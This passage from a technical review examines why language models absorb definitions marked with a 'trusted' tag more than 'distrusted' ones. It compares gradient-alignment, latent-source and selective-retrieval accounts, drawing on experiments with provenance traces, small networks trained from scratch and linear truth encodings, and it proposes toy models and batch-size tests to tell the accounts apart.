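These results make tag lookup unlikely. With the standard order, the model is not trained to recover the tag from the alias, so lookup should produce little or no gap, but a gap appears. With the order alias, entity, tag, the model could recover the entity from the alias and then the tag from both, so lookup should produce a gap, but identity questions show no significant one. This second result is weaker evidence because the model would have to complete both steps before answering, which may be too hard for a model of this size.

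The other versions fit the identity questions better. The tag has to come before the entity to have its main effect if it affects how strongly the model stores the entity, or if it affects where the model stores the entity and retrieval favours one location. The second possibility is selective retrieval without tag lookup. In that case, the tag acts while the model learns the definition, and the retrieval preference acts while the model answers.

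The accuracy gap cannot show which of these two versions is correct. In the earlier formula for how an update on a definition changes an answer, the definition contributes its slopes $\delta_t$ and activations $h_t$, and the question contributes its activation $u$. Stage 1 could have changed either contribution, but the change in the answer depends only on their product.

Gradient alignment predicts much the same pattern. When a definition is ordered alias, entity, tag, the part of its gradient that concerns the entity is the same for both tags, so that part aligns equally well with a question's gradient. With the reversed orders, the definition trains a prediction that the questions do not use, so its gradient should align poorly with the questions' gradients under either tag. The word-order results are therefore evidence against tag lookup, but they do not support the latent-source account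 over gradient alignment.

All of these versions must still explain how predicting the tag could produce the weaker gap on ordinary questions when the order is alias, entity, tag. In Stage 1 the final tag is predictable because it is the trusted one if the entity fits the answers about the alias. The model can therefore lower its loss by comparing the entity with what it has learned about the alias.

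When the trusted tag follows "bgn Darwin" in Stage 2, the update makes that tag more probable in this position. It could do this partly by changing what the model has learned about bgn so that it fits Darwin better. The distrusted tag would have the opposite effect. Such updates could change answers about centuries and occupations without linking the alias to a name, which would explain why identity questions show no significant gap. If this conjecture is right, the remaining gap arises while the model is learning rather than while it is answering.

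### Traces of when and where a model learned a fact

The idea that the trust signal acts while the model is answering would be more plausible if models generally kept a usable record of where their knowledge came from. They do keep some traces of their training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that even the text a model produces can reveal something about its training data and the order in which the model was trained on it.

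The closest evidence comes from Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets, one after another. Each dataset had questions and answers about different people under aliases, with no definitions or tags. They then gave the model new questions about the aliases and averaged its activations for each dataset. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay on a straight line in training order.

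A linear probe could distinguish aliases in the first dataset from aliases in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases it had not been trained on. The researchers also fine-tuned a model that had been trained on two datasets, one after the other, to report which dataset an alias came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of that fine-tuning, so the model itself can access the information. Differences in activation size or in the model's confidence did not fully explain the signal.

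The signal also persisted through 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together. The probe still scored about 63% afterward, although nothing in the mixed training rewarded the distinction. The researchers suggest that the distinction remained because it did no harm, so nothing pushed gradient descent to remove it. The way a model treats the two tags could outlast Stage 1 for the same reason.

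Nevertheless, these results do not support tag lookup. Training order could help the model distinguish the tags only if the definitions with each tag came at different times in training, but each stage of the tag experiment mixes both kinds. When Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger mixed their six datasets from the start, the probe's accuracy fell to 50%. They also say they cannot claim that models use the signal in ordinary question answering.

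If anything, their success makes the earlier failure more informative, because the same kind of probe could detect a trace of training from questions about aliases. However, they had 6,400 aliases per dataset to train the probe when they used two datasets, several times as many as the tag experiment could supply, and they used a different model.

Explicit training can teach a model to use provenance while answering. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two eight-billion-parameter models on five datasets. In a special mode, the models had to add the name of the source dataset after each answer. They named the right source about 96% of the time on held-out questions. They also learned to refuse nearly all questions from one chosen dataset and almost none from the others.

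This is a working example of read-time control by source, but the training rewarded it directly. The models also did not need to remember where they had learned a particular fact, because the datasets cover different subjects, such as medical advice and invented authors, and a question's subject is a clue to its source. A separate classifier with one billion parameters identified the source slightly more often, at about 98%. In the tag experiment, a question about bgn offers no such clue, because the alias is a random string and the questions have the same form for both tags.

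## What small networks trained from scratch show

Pythia-2.8B had trained on a large collection of text before it encountered either tag, and it may have learned from that text that some writers are more reliable than others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the tag effect in two small networks that had no such background because they were trained from scratch on artificial data. Other researchers have used small networks to study how a hidden variable for truth could arise.

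### Aliases for numbers

In one task, each alias stands for a whole number from 0 to 99. A definition is a tag followed by an alias and a number, as in "[tag] xyz 42". A question gives an alias and a list of eight numbers, and asks whether the alias's number is in the list. If xyz is 42, the answer for the list 2, 31, 95, 42, 8, 27, 6, 74 is "Yes". The network has the same architecture as Pythia-70M but starts from random parameters, and its vocabulary has one token for each tag, alias and number.

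In Stage 1, the network trains on 6,400 of the 8,000 aliases, each with a definition and 12 questions, half with the answer "Yes" and half with "No". Of these aliases, 3,200 have a trusted-tag definition and 3,200 have a distrusted-tag definition that contradicts the answers. The other 1,600 aliases, split evenly between the tags, have only a definition, which the network sees in Stage 2. Stage 1 runs for 100 epochs and Stage 2 for 40.

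Across 50 random seeds, the network answered questions about new aliases more accurately when their definitions carried the trusted tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect weak but very statistically significant.

Pythia-2.8B needed facts from pretraining to detect that a definition contradicted the answers. In the number task, the questions alone contain enough information for this check. If the lists are random, two lists that contain an alias's number share on average only about 0.5 other numbers, and six such lists are almost always enough to identify the alias's number.

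This also means that a network could answer the questions without using the definitions. When the researchers gave it more training questions per alias, accuracy on held-out questions easily reached 99%, but trusted-tag definitions stopped making a difference in either stage. The network had presumably learned each number from the questions, so it had little to gain from connecting definitions with answers.

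The result fits poorly with a simple version of the latent-source account. More questions make it easier to confirm that the trusted tag's definitions are true, so in the Bayesian model they should preserve or increase trust in that tag. But the effect disappeared, which suggests that a source's statements must help lower the training loss as well as be accurate. Defenders of the account could reply that a network has to use definitions at all before it can use some more than others. The result better fits the idea that gradient alignment is a by-product of learning to use definitions. However, the researchers mention it only as an observation and don't give results for different numbers of questions.

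### Aliases made of digits

The other task uses images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An alias is a three-by-three grid of digits, and it stands for a grid of nine labels, such as A or B. A definition shows the digits below a row of black and white squares that serves as the tag, and the network must output all nine labels. A question shows the digits with a border around one of them, and the network must output the label for that cell.

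The network is a ConvNeXt V2 with 28.6 million parameters, a convolutional network that applies the same small filters across an image. It trained for 120,000 steps on a mixture of old and new aliases, so there was no separate Stage 2. With about 50 or more pairs of aliases and label grids, the network did much better on questions about new aliases with the trusted tag than on those with the distrusted tag. The gap grew with the number of pairs.

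The network seems to need 50 pairs because, with few grids to learn, it can memorise each one separately and gains little from a general rule about tags. A lack of evidence about the tags is probably not the reason, since ten consistent definitions already bring the Bayesian model's estimate of reliability to 11/12.

For each alias with training questions, the questions always left out one of the nine cells. The network could not infer that cell's label from the answers for the other eight, so trusted definitions remained useful however many questions it saw. In the number task, by contrast, enough questions make the definitions redundant. This difference may partly explain why the image effect is clearer.

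The image network also receives the tag and all the digits at once, and it outputs only labels, so it never has to predict a tag. Learning to predict the tag might explain the weaker gap that language models showed when the tag came last, but it cannot explain the gap between image aliases.

### What the two tasks rule out

Neither network had trained on human text, so the tag effect does not require language pretraining. The image network shows that the effect does not require a transformer or next-token prediction either. The effect therefore cannot depend only on personas that a language model learned from the web. The number-list effect was weak, though, so personas could still strengthen the effect in pretrained models.

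The tasks do not distinguish between gradient alignment and latent-source inference, because a network can learn both to align some gradients and to represent a tag's reliability as a variable from the Stage 1 data alone. They also do not settle the role of SGD's variance penalty, because the number network was trained with Adafactor and the image network with AdamW, both members of the Adam family. These networks did encounter sources of different reliability, unlike the small transformer in which Huang and colleagues proved that facts can transfer without batch noise. However, the researchers did not examine how either network represented the difference in reliability.

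### A network that learns to track truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) uses data in which tracking truth lowers the training loss. Each text has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Every subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. Both attributes in a text are correct with probability $\rho$, and otherwise both are random. A network should therefore be much less confident that "Tokyo" comes next after reading "France Oslo Japan" than after reading "France Paris Japan".

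The benefit of tracking truth is easy to calculate when the number of possible attributes, $|\mathcal{A}|$, is large. Suppose a network has learned all the correct attributes and has to predict $y'$.

| | Loss on a true text | Loss on a random text |
|---|---|---|
| Network that tracks truth | $0$ | $\log \lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert$ |
| Network that does not | $-\log \rho$ | $\log \lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert - \log(1-\rho)$ |

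True texts make up a fraction $\rho$ of the data, so tracking truth saves on average

$$-\rho \log \rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho) = H_2(\rho),$$

which is the binary entropy of $\rho$. With logarithms to base 2, the saving is one bit per text at $\rho = 0.5$ and about 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$. It is zero when every text is true.

Real text would offer a similar benefit if false statements tended to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. The annotators had marked about 2.1% of the events analysed as certainly not having happened. Two events from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is indirect because an accurate article can report that something did not happen.

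### How the network separates true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues analyzed a transformer with a single layer. At each position, attention multiplies the vector for each token so far by a matrix $W$, averages the results, and adds the average to the vector for the current token. A normalization step then divides the sum by its length. Each token $z$ has an input direction $e_z$ and an output direction $u_z$, and all these directions are perpendicular to one another. A larger component along $u_z$ makes $z$ more likely to be the next token.

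After training, $W$ has roughly this effect on a subject and an attribute:

$$W e_x = \beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \alpha_1 e_x, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y,$$

where the four coefficients are positive and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs. The subject "France" thus adds a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts "France". The attribute "Paris" adds "France" and subtracts the prediction of "Paris". If the coefficients are equal, the two contributions cancel completely. With "France Oslo" they do not cancel, because "Oslo" adds "Norway" and subtracts "Oslo". The squared length of the sum is larger by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$ for a false pair than for a true one.

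Suppose all four coefficients are 1. At the attribute, the vector also contains the token's own direction and a direction for its position, each of length 1, so its squared length is 2 for a true pair. A false pair leaves four extra terms. Averaging over two tokens halves each one, so the squared length is 2 + 4 × 0.25 = 3. Normalization divides the true vector by 1.41 and the false one by 1.73. The position component, which was 1 in both cases, becomes 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one. A linear probe can then separate true pairs from false ones with a threshold on this component.

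Before normalization, no linear probe can separate the true pairs from the false ones. The vectors for "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" have the same sum as those for "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". The linear scores of the two true pairs therefore have the same sum as those of the two false pairs, so the true pairs cannot both be above the threshold while the false pairs are both below it.

Normalization also makes the truth signal useful. At the second subject, the leftover terms from a false pair make the vector longer, so dividing by its length weakens the prediction of $g(x')$. The network is therefore less confident after a false statement than after a true one, which lowers the loss.

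### Memorization before truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer network whose embeddings and attention pattern could also change. The training data had 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a truth rate of 99%. Within 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute for more than 99% of true texts, but it was wrongly just as confident on false texts. A linear truth direction emerged abruptly only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the network began to lower its confidence after false statements.

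The order makes sense because a network can distinguish a wrong attribute from the right one only after it has learned the right one. Raising the share of true texts delayed the second phase, but the direction still emerged when 99.9% of texts were true.

When all texts were true, the fully trained network did not develop a truth direction, but the simpler version with fixed attention did. Nothing in the data rewarded the simpler network for separating true from false, so this ability was a side effect of how it stored facts and normalized its activations. The fully trained network probably lost the ability because its attention learned to ignore the first pair. This is relevant to the objection that no loss in Stage 2 rewards a model for treating the tags differently, because a network can acquire a usable distinction without being rewarded for it. However, further training can also remove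 the information the distinction depends on.

The mechanism explains only part of what happens in large models. In Llama 3 8B, the correct completion of a statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding a vector that pointed from the model's average activation for false statements to its average for true ones tended to raise the probability of the correct completion again. This is evidence that this truth direction affects the model's predictions.

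The two phases are harder to see in pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Between steps 1,000 and 143,000, the share of facts the model completed correctly rose from 0.6% to 87.5%. The score of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the two measures rose together for much of training, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization itself created the separation in this model. They present their mechanism as one of several possible routes.

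"True" in these experiments means only that the training data usually pair the attribute with the subject. This limits what we can conclude about truth from the result, but it makes the comparison with the tag experiment closer, because there too a source counts as reliable when it agrees with the rest of the data.

### Truthful and untruthful agents

Joshi and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on arithmetic equations that, unlike the four-token texts, each began with a token naming the source, or "agent". Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning. For example, if these were addition and subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 would give 5 under the correct meaning and 1 under the incorrect one. Truthful agents used the correct meaning of each operator 80% to 100% of the time, and untruthful agents did so at most 20% of the time.

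One experiment tested whether the network could judge an agent's truthfulness on an operator it had never seen paired with that agent. Three agents appeared with all four operators; two were always truthful and one was always untruthful. Four more agents, ranging from untruthful to truthful, appeared with only three of the operators. On the fourth operator, the network gave correct answers for the most truthful of these four agents and incorrect answers for the least truthful.

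The researchers repeated the experiment with three fully observed agents, each truthful on a different pair of operators. No group of agents was reliable in general, and the clear pattern disappeared. The network gave incorrect answers even for the most truthful of the partly observed agents, apparently because that agent resembled one that was wrong about the fourth operator. Generalizing trust therefore required sources that were consistently reliable or consistently unreliable. The two tags are the simplest case that meets this condition.

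Joshi and colleagues also examined how the network chose its answer. They trained one linear probe to predict the correct answer and another to predict the incorrect one, using the network's activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. They tested the probes on new equations with the fourth operator. As a control, they trained probes to predict the answer of an unrelated operation.

| | Most truthful agent | Least truthful agent |
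|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100% | 93% |
| Control for the correct answer | 46% | 48% |
| Incorrect answer | 79% | 96% |
| Control for the incorrect answer | 24% | 25% |

The network appears to compute both answers for either agent and then select one. Under selective retrieval, a model would make a similar choice when it answers a question, but between stored definitions rather than computed answers. The result therefore makes it more plausible that a transformer can learn selective retrieval. But in this network the agent's token comes immediately before the answer, while a question about bgn or qwe contains no tag.

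A network can also learn a numerical weight for a kind of statement. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) describes small transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in a prompt. Some prompts also contained a description of the likely solution, and the description was relevant with a fixed probability. When a prompt has no examples, the best prediction is the description's prediction multiplied by this probability, much as the Bayesian model weights a statement by its source's reliability. Networks trained with a probability of 0.9 used a weight of about 0.88. They used the same weight when every test description was relevant, because a description alone gave no sign that its reliability had changed. The weight was fixed in their parameters by training, and it governed how they used a description in the prompt, not how much they learned from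 one.

### Errors that follow a rule

In both the arithmetic-agent data and the four-token texts, true and false statements are easy to tell apart because the false ones come from particular agents or occur together. Training data could also contain contradictory statements with no sign of who made them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one.

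In one version, the errors were random. In another, they followed a consistent false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab+c$ instead of $ab+ac$. Correct and incorrect solutions were equally common, so frequency could not explain any preference for the correct ones.

Researchers usually test for such a preference by comparing the correct solution with one incorrect solution. Krestnikov shows that this comparison is biased when an error can take many forms. Suppose a network has no preference and assigns half of its probability to the correct answer. If it cannot predict which of 12 possible errors will occur, it may divide the other half equally among them, about 4% each. The correct answer then has a much higher probability than any single error, even though the errors together also have a probability of 50%.

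The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the errors that the data generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{error}_i)}.$$

A network that merely matches the frequencies in its training data scores 50%, however many forms the error can take.

| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the data | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution wins | Consistent false rule: share, equal lengths |
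|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution holds 59.0% of the probability, 9 points above chance. Comparing it with the single error in the data gives an excess of 27.6 points, three times as much. The share of pairs in which the correct solution wins is 37.4 points above chance, which overstates the preference fourfold. On a separate set of problems, the correct solution held 59.4% of the probability at this model size, so the modest preference does not depend on one dataset.

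The low shares of the smaller networks do not mean that they preferred errors, because small networks give some probability to strings that never occurred in training. In a related test with no errors in the training data, the smallest network gave only 64.1% of its probability to the correct answers, compared with 99.7% for the largest. The smaller networks could therefore have a small preference for correct solutions that this measure does not show.

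Networks of every size showed no preference for the correct solution over the one that followed the consistent false rule. The table includes only problems where both solutions have the same length, because the false ones were slightly shorter on average and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. The exception was a different kind of rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each solution. The correct answer held 55.6% of the probability against this rule at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference.

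Another experiment varied how well the network could predict which error would occur. Each false answer to a multiplication was the correct product plus an offset from a ten-entry table. In the easiest version, the last digit of one of the numbers selected the offset, so a network could learn the rule and predict the error. For example, 23 × 4 would always become 92 plus the entry for 3. All versions used the same list of possible errors for scoring.

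With random errors, the correct answer's share was about 55% in a network with 474 million parameters. The share fell to 43.4%, about 7 points below chance, when the network could easily learn how the error was selected. It was about 49% when the selection depended on two or three digits, which was harder to learn. The difference between random errors and the easily learned rule persisted in networks with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

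Even when its share fell below 50%, the correct answer was still more probable than the false rule's answer, with 65.1% of the probability when only those two are compared. The share fell below 50% because the network also assigned probability to other errors, which may reflect less confidence in the arithmetic rather than a stronger tendency to follow the false rule. The networks in the two conditions also trained on different sets of problems, so they may not have been equally good at multiplication.

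Krestnikov originally argued that networks prefer whichever set of answers has the shorter description. The main evidence was that pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when errors came from two false rules instead of one. But the correct answer's share stayed at about 48%, so the apparent preference came from splitting the probability between two errors. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference depends on description length.

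These findings limit what a latent variable for trust could represent. Next-token training did little to favour correct answers as such, and a consistent false system usually performed as well as the correct one. If the Stage 1 answers came from a consistent false system, a source that agreed with them would presumably have the same advantage as the trusted tag. The distrusted definitions in the actual experiment resemble the random errors, because they name people unrelated to the answers.

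### From reading to learning

In the experiments on hidden truth variables, the evidence about truth and the prediction it affects are in the same text. Ravfogel and colleagues' transformer processes the first pair before it predicts the second attribute, and Joshi and colleagues' transformer processes the agent's token before it answers. Krestnikov's networks can predict an error only from the current problem. None of the three studies trains a network further to test whether it then learns more from some new texts than from others.

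The equations for the one-layer transformer suggest how inference within a text might lead to such a change. Suppose the network has learned to separate true pairs from false ones and then trains on a text whose second subject, $x'$, is new. Its gradient contains the factor $1/\lVert v \rVert$, where $v$ is the vector before normalization. One SGD step therefore strengthens the link from $x'$ to $y'$ by approximately

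$$\frac{\eta\,(1-p)}{3\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $p$ is the probability of $y'$ before the step and the 3 comes from averaging over three tokens. If the four coefficients are all 1, the length of $v$ is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ after a true pair and $\sqrt{2 + 4/9} \approx 1.56$ after a false one. The network would store the new fact about 10% less strongly after a false statement. If the coefficients were 3, the difference would be about 42%. A later question that mentioned only $x'$ would then retrieve the fact less well, even though it contained no sign of the earlier falsehood.

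Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this consequence of their equations, and it only partly fits the tag experiment. If a network stored the fact less strongly, it would also predict $y'$ less well within the training text, but the two tags' definitions have nearly identical losses in Stage 2.

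## Predictions that separate the accounts

A model with a few parameters can produce the tag effect at read-time or at write-time. The two versions below are illustrations, not published results. In both, the answer is a score from 0 (no more than a guess) to 1 (exactly what the definition implies).

### Two small models with the same numbers

In the read-time version, each alias has a separate store $m_t$ for each tag $t$. A definition fills the store for its own tag, and the answer adds up the stores after multiplying each by a retrieval weight $r_t$:

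$$L_{\text{def}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - m_t)^2, \qquad \text{answer} = \sum_t r_t m_t, \qquad L_{\text{question}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{answer})^2.$$

Suppose that after Stage 1 the trusted tag has a weight $r_t$ of 0.9 and the distrusted tag has a weight of 0.1. The stores for a new alias are empty, so the slope of the definition's loss is −1 for either tag, and a step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the store to 0.5. The answer then rises by 0.45 with the trusted tag and by 0.05 with the distrusted one. The slope of the question's loss with respect to the store is $-r_t$, so the inner product of the two gradients is $(-1)(-r_t) = r_t$.

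In the write-time version, each alias has one store $m$, whatever the tag, and the answer is simply $m$. The model predicts the definition from the store and from a separate memorized term $s$, which questions do not use:

$$L_{\text{def}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c_t m - s)^2, \qquad L_{\text{question}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - m)^2.$$

The number $c_t$ measures how much the model relies on the store when it predicts definitions with tag $t$, say 0.9 for the trusted tag and 0.1 for the distrusted one. Starting from $m = s = 0$, the same step raises the store by $0.5\,c_t$, and the inner product is $c_t$.

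| | Read-time model | Write-time model |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the answer, trusted tag | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Rise in the answer, distrusted tag | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Inner product of the gradients | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| What the definition leaves behind | An equally full store for either tag | A fuller store if the tag is trusted |
| Separate record of the tag | Yes, in which store is full | No |

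The accuracy gap and the inner products are the same in both models, so neither can distinguish the models. A researcher who measured only these would find "gradient alignment" in a model that stores both definitions equally well but uses only one.

Two other measurements differ between the models, but they favour different ones. The first is the training loss. After the step, the read-time model has an error of 0.5 on either definition, while the write-time model has 0.095 on the trusted one and 0.495 on the distrusted one. The nearly identical losses in the real experiment therefore favour the read-time model. The write-time model can also produce nearly equal losses if memorization accounts for most of the reduction in error. With ten memorizing parameters instead of one and a learning rate of 0.05, the errors become 0.46 and 0.50, but the answers rise by only 0.045 and 0.005. Krasheninnikov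 and colleagues observed roughly this combination of a small gap in accuracy and nearly equal losses.

The other measurement is the length of the definition's gradient. It is 1 for both tags in the read-time model. In the write-time model it is 1.35 for the trusted tag and 1.00 for the distrusted one, and the researchers did measure longer gradients for trusted-tag definitions. But they also measured longer gradients for the questions about those aliases. The model had not yet trained on any of the aliases, and the questions contain no tag, so neither account predicts this difference. It may be due to chance or to some detail of the measurement, and the same could be true of the difference between the definitions.

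### How the difference between tags arises

The value of $c_t$ has to come from Stage 1. To follow its growth, give each alias a definition with value $d$ and an answer with value $y$, each either 1 or −1. The errors are $e = d - c_t m - s$ on the definition and $y - m$ on the question. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step of full-batch descent makes these changes:

$$\Delta m = 0.5\,\big[(y - m) + c_t e\big], \qquad \Delta s = 0.5\, e, \qquad \Delta c_t = 0.5 \times \text{average of } m e.$$

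All aliases with the same tag share $c_t$, so its update is the average over those aliases. Everything starts at zero. If definitions and answers always agree, the steps for an alias with $d = y = 1$ are as follows.

| Step | Store $m$ | Memorized term $s$ | Reliance $c_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.184 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.188 |

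After that, $c_t$ settles at about 0.18. It grows because the questions move the store towards the right answer before the definition is fully learned, so relying on the store reduces the definition's error.

Now suppose that answers agree with definitions for half of the aliases and are opposite for the other half, as they would be on average if answers and definitions were independent. At the second step, $me$ is 0.25 for the first half and −0.25 for the second, so the average is zero and $c_t$ stays at zero. In a random sample, the two halves would not cancel exactly, but $c_t$ would stay close to zero. In the real experiment, the distrusted definitions name people unrelated to the answers, which is closer to independence than to systematic opposition.

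Every step uses all the data, so there is no minibatch noise, but the trusted tag still ends with better-aligned gradients. The read-time model behaves the same way if it can also memorize each answer separately. Swapping definition and question then turns one model's equations into the other's, and $r_t$ rises to the same 0.18.

The factorized network that Huang and colleagues analysed is a published parallel, since it also carries facts over by multiplying learned quantities and needs no batch noise. They also tested whether large models pick up arbitrary regularities as readily. They fine-tuned five language models of seven to nine billion parameters on invented people, with a made-up rule linking each person's country to a programming language. The training data gave both facts for only a fifth of the people. For the others, the models ranked ten candidate answers. Guessing among the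 five programming languages would put the right one at an average rank of 2, where 0 is the top. Four models did better, with averages from 0.15 to 1.48, and Qwen-2-7B did worse, at 3.63. Most of the models therefore extended an arbitrary but consistent rule to new cases. A model could likewise learn the consistent relation between trusted definitions and answers in Stage 1, and extend it to new cases, without any concept of trust.

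Gradient measurements alone therefore cannot decide between the accounts. Experiments have to change something that matters to one account and not to the other.

### Tags that are only partly reliable

Krasheninnikov and colleagues have already run one relevant test, the experiment in which they made the tags less reliable.

At 50% reliability, the tag effect was absent, but the model still absorbed definitions more when they agreed with the answers, whichever tag they had. Both accounts predict this. In the write-time model, equal reliability gives both tags the same $c_t$, and a Bayesian reasoner trusts both equally.

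The result at 95% is more informative, because the model relied more on the tag than on the answers when the two conflicted.

This is far from ideal reasoning, as a short calculation shows. Since 95% of distrusted-tag definitions are wrong, the odds against one are 19 to 1 before any answers are seen. Suppose an unrelated person would fit the answer about gender half the time and each of four other answers one time in ten, independently. All five answers would then fit by chance only once in 20,000 cases. If they all fit, the odds become $20{,}000/19$, or about 1,050 to 1 in favour of the definition. A trusted-tag definition that the answers contradict should be rejected however reliable its tag, because the contradiction shows that the definition is false.

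This is evidence against a model that weighs each definition properly, but not against latent-source inference in general. In the read-time model, a trusted name has a retrieval weight of 0.9 even if the answers about that alias contradict it, and a distrusted name has a weight of 0.1 even if they support it. The write-time model also gives each tag a single number. Either model would let the tag outweigh the facts about a particular alias, and so would gradient alignment that depends on the tag. The experiment suggests that Stage 1 teaches a habit attached to the tag, but doesn't show how that habit arises.

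Experiments with tags that are just over 50% reliable could test both simple models. In the Bayesian model, the difference in trust between the tags grows linearly with their reliability. In the gradient-alignment model, the first change in $c_t$ is also proportional to the excess of agreeing over opposing cases. A sharp threshold would therefore count against both models, but a straight line would not distinguish between them.

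### A tag the model has never met

The simple Bayesian model predicts that performance with the unfamiliar third tag in Stage 2 will fall between performance with the other two. But on the question about a person's name, the language model did better with the third tag than with the trusted one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.

When all the data were used in a single training stage, the trusted tag instead did better than the third tag, as the Bayesian model predicts. In both versions, the third tag appears only on definitions without questions, so the evidence about its reliability is the same. A reasoner who updates on that evidence should rank the tags the same way whatever order the data arrive in. The dependence on the training schedule counts against the simple Bayesian ranking, even though the trusted tag stays ahead of the distrusted one in both versions.

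The age of the aliases cannot explain the result. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed in *Fresh in memory* that activations encode how recently a model trained on an alias, but in two-stage training all the Stage 2 aliases are equally new and only the tags differ in age.

The write-time model suggests a possible explanation. After 20 passes over Stage 1, the network may have an efficient way to memorize definitions that begin with either old tag, so a smaller part of each update reaches the answers. If $k$ parameters share the memorized term and $c_t$ stays fixed, training a definition to completion leaves the answer at

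$$m = \frac{c_t}{k + c_t^2}.$$

A trusted tag with $c_t = 0.9$ and ten memorizing parameters ends at 0.08. An unfamiliar tag with $c_t = 0.5$ and one such parameter ends much higher, at 0.40, despite its lower $c_t$. In single-stage training, the network trains on all three tags for equally long, so $k$ would be similar and the tag with the higher $c_t$ would end higher.

Researchers could easily test this conjecture by including the third tag in Stage 1, on definitions that have no questions. This would train the network to memorize such definitions without teaching it whether they are reliable. If the conjecture is right, the third tag should lose its advantage over the trusted one in Stage 2.

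Gradient alignment does not predict the third tag's rank until someone measures that tag's gradients. The first-order formula implies that the third tag's definitions should have larger inner products with the name question than trusted-tag definitions do, at least over most of Stage 2. The published measurements compare only the trusted and distrusted tags.

### Batch size at equal training loss

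The original batch-size experiment could not distinguish a decline in the tag effect from a general decline in performance. A better comparison would train with several batch sizes until the runs have the same training loss on definitions and on questions before comparing the tags. The gap between tags should still shrink as batches grow if minibatch noise causes the alignment, but it should stay about the same if the effect comes from learning how reliable the tags are. The write-time model also predicts little change, because its $c_t$ grows even without minibatch noise.

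A fair comparison of batch sizes would need separate optimizer settings for large batches. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that, across batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, smaller batches gave a low loss over a wider range of the Adam optimizer's learning rates and averaging periods. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report using their software library's default values for everything except the optimizer, the batch size and the number of epochs. Some of the damage from large batches may therefore come from settings that suited only small ones.

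Plain SGD allows a sharper test of the theory. When the dataset is much larger than a batch, the variance penalty depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, so batches of 32 with a learning rate of 0.01 should produce nearly the same penalty as batches of 256 with a learning rate of 0.08. Scaling both by the same factor should therefore preserve the gap, while changing the batch size alone should not. The comparison is imperfect because the penalty on the full gradient, which depends on the learning rate alone, would be eight times as strong in the second case.

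Models with equal training loss can generalize differently. In the image experiment of Geiping and colleagues, full-batch training with gradient clipping reached about the same training loss as SGD, but its test error remained near 6%, compared with about 4% for SGD. Researchers would therefore need to compare the tags at equal accuracy on held-out Stage 1 questions, as well as at equal training loss. They should also subtract the guessing rate from each tag's score and report the ratio of the results, since the difference in percentage points shrinks whenever the model absorbs less from both tags.

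### Full batches with an explicit penalty

Another way to test the role of the noise is to remove it and then add its supposed effect back. Random noise would be a poor substitute. When Geiping and colleagues added it to full-batch gradients in their image experiment, accuracy fell from 75% to 61% with one kind of noise and rose only to 79% with another, while ordinary SGD reached 96%.

Dandi and colleagues designed a more suitable method, GradAlign. It divides the data into $n$ groups and computes each group's gradient $g_k$ and the average gradient $g$. It then evaluates each group's gradient again at a slightly shifted point, $\theta + \beta(g_k - g)$, and averages the results. To first order in $\beta$, this average is

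$$\nabla L + \beta \nabla R, \qquad R = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert g_k - g \rVert^2.$$

One GradAlign update uses all the data and reduces the gradient variance between groups. Ordinary SGD corresponds to $\beta = \eta/2$, so the strength of its penalty depends on the learning rate $\eta$. With GradAlign, researchers can vary $\beta$ and hold everything else fixed.

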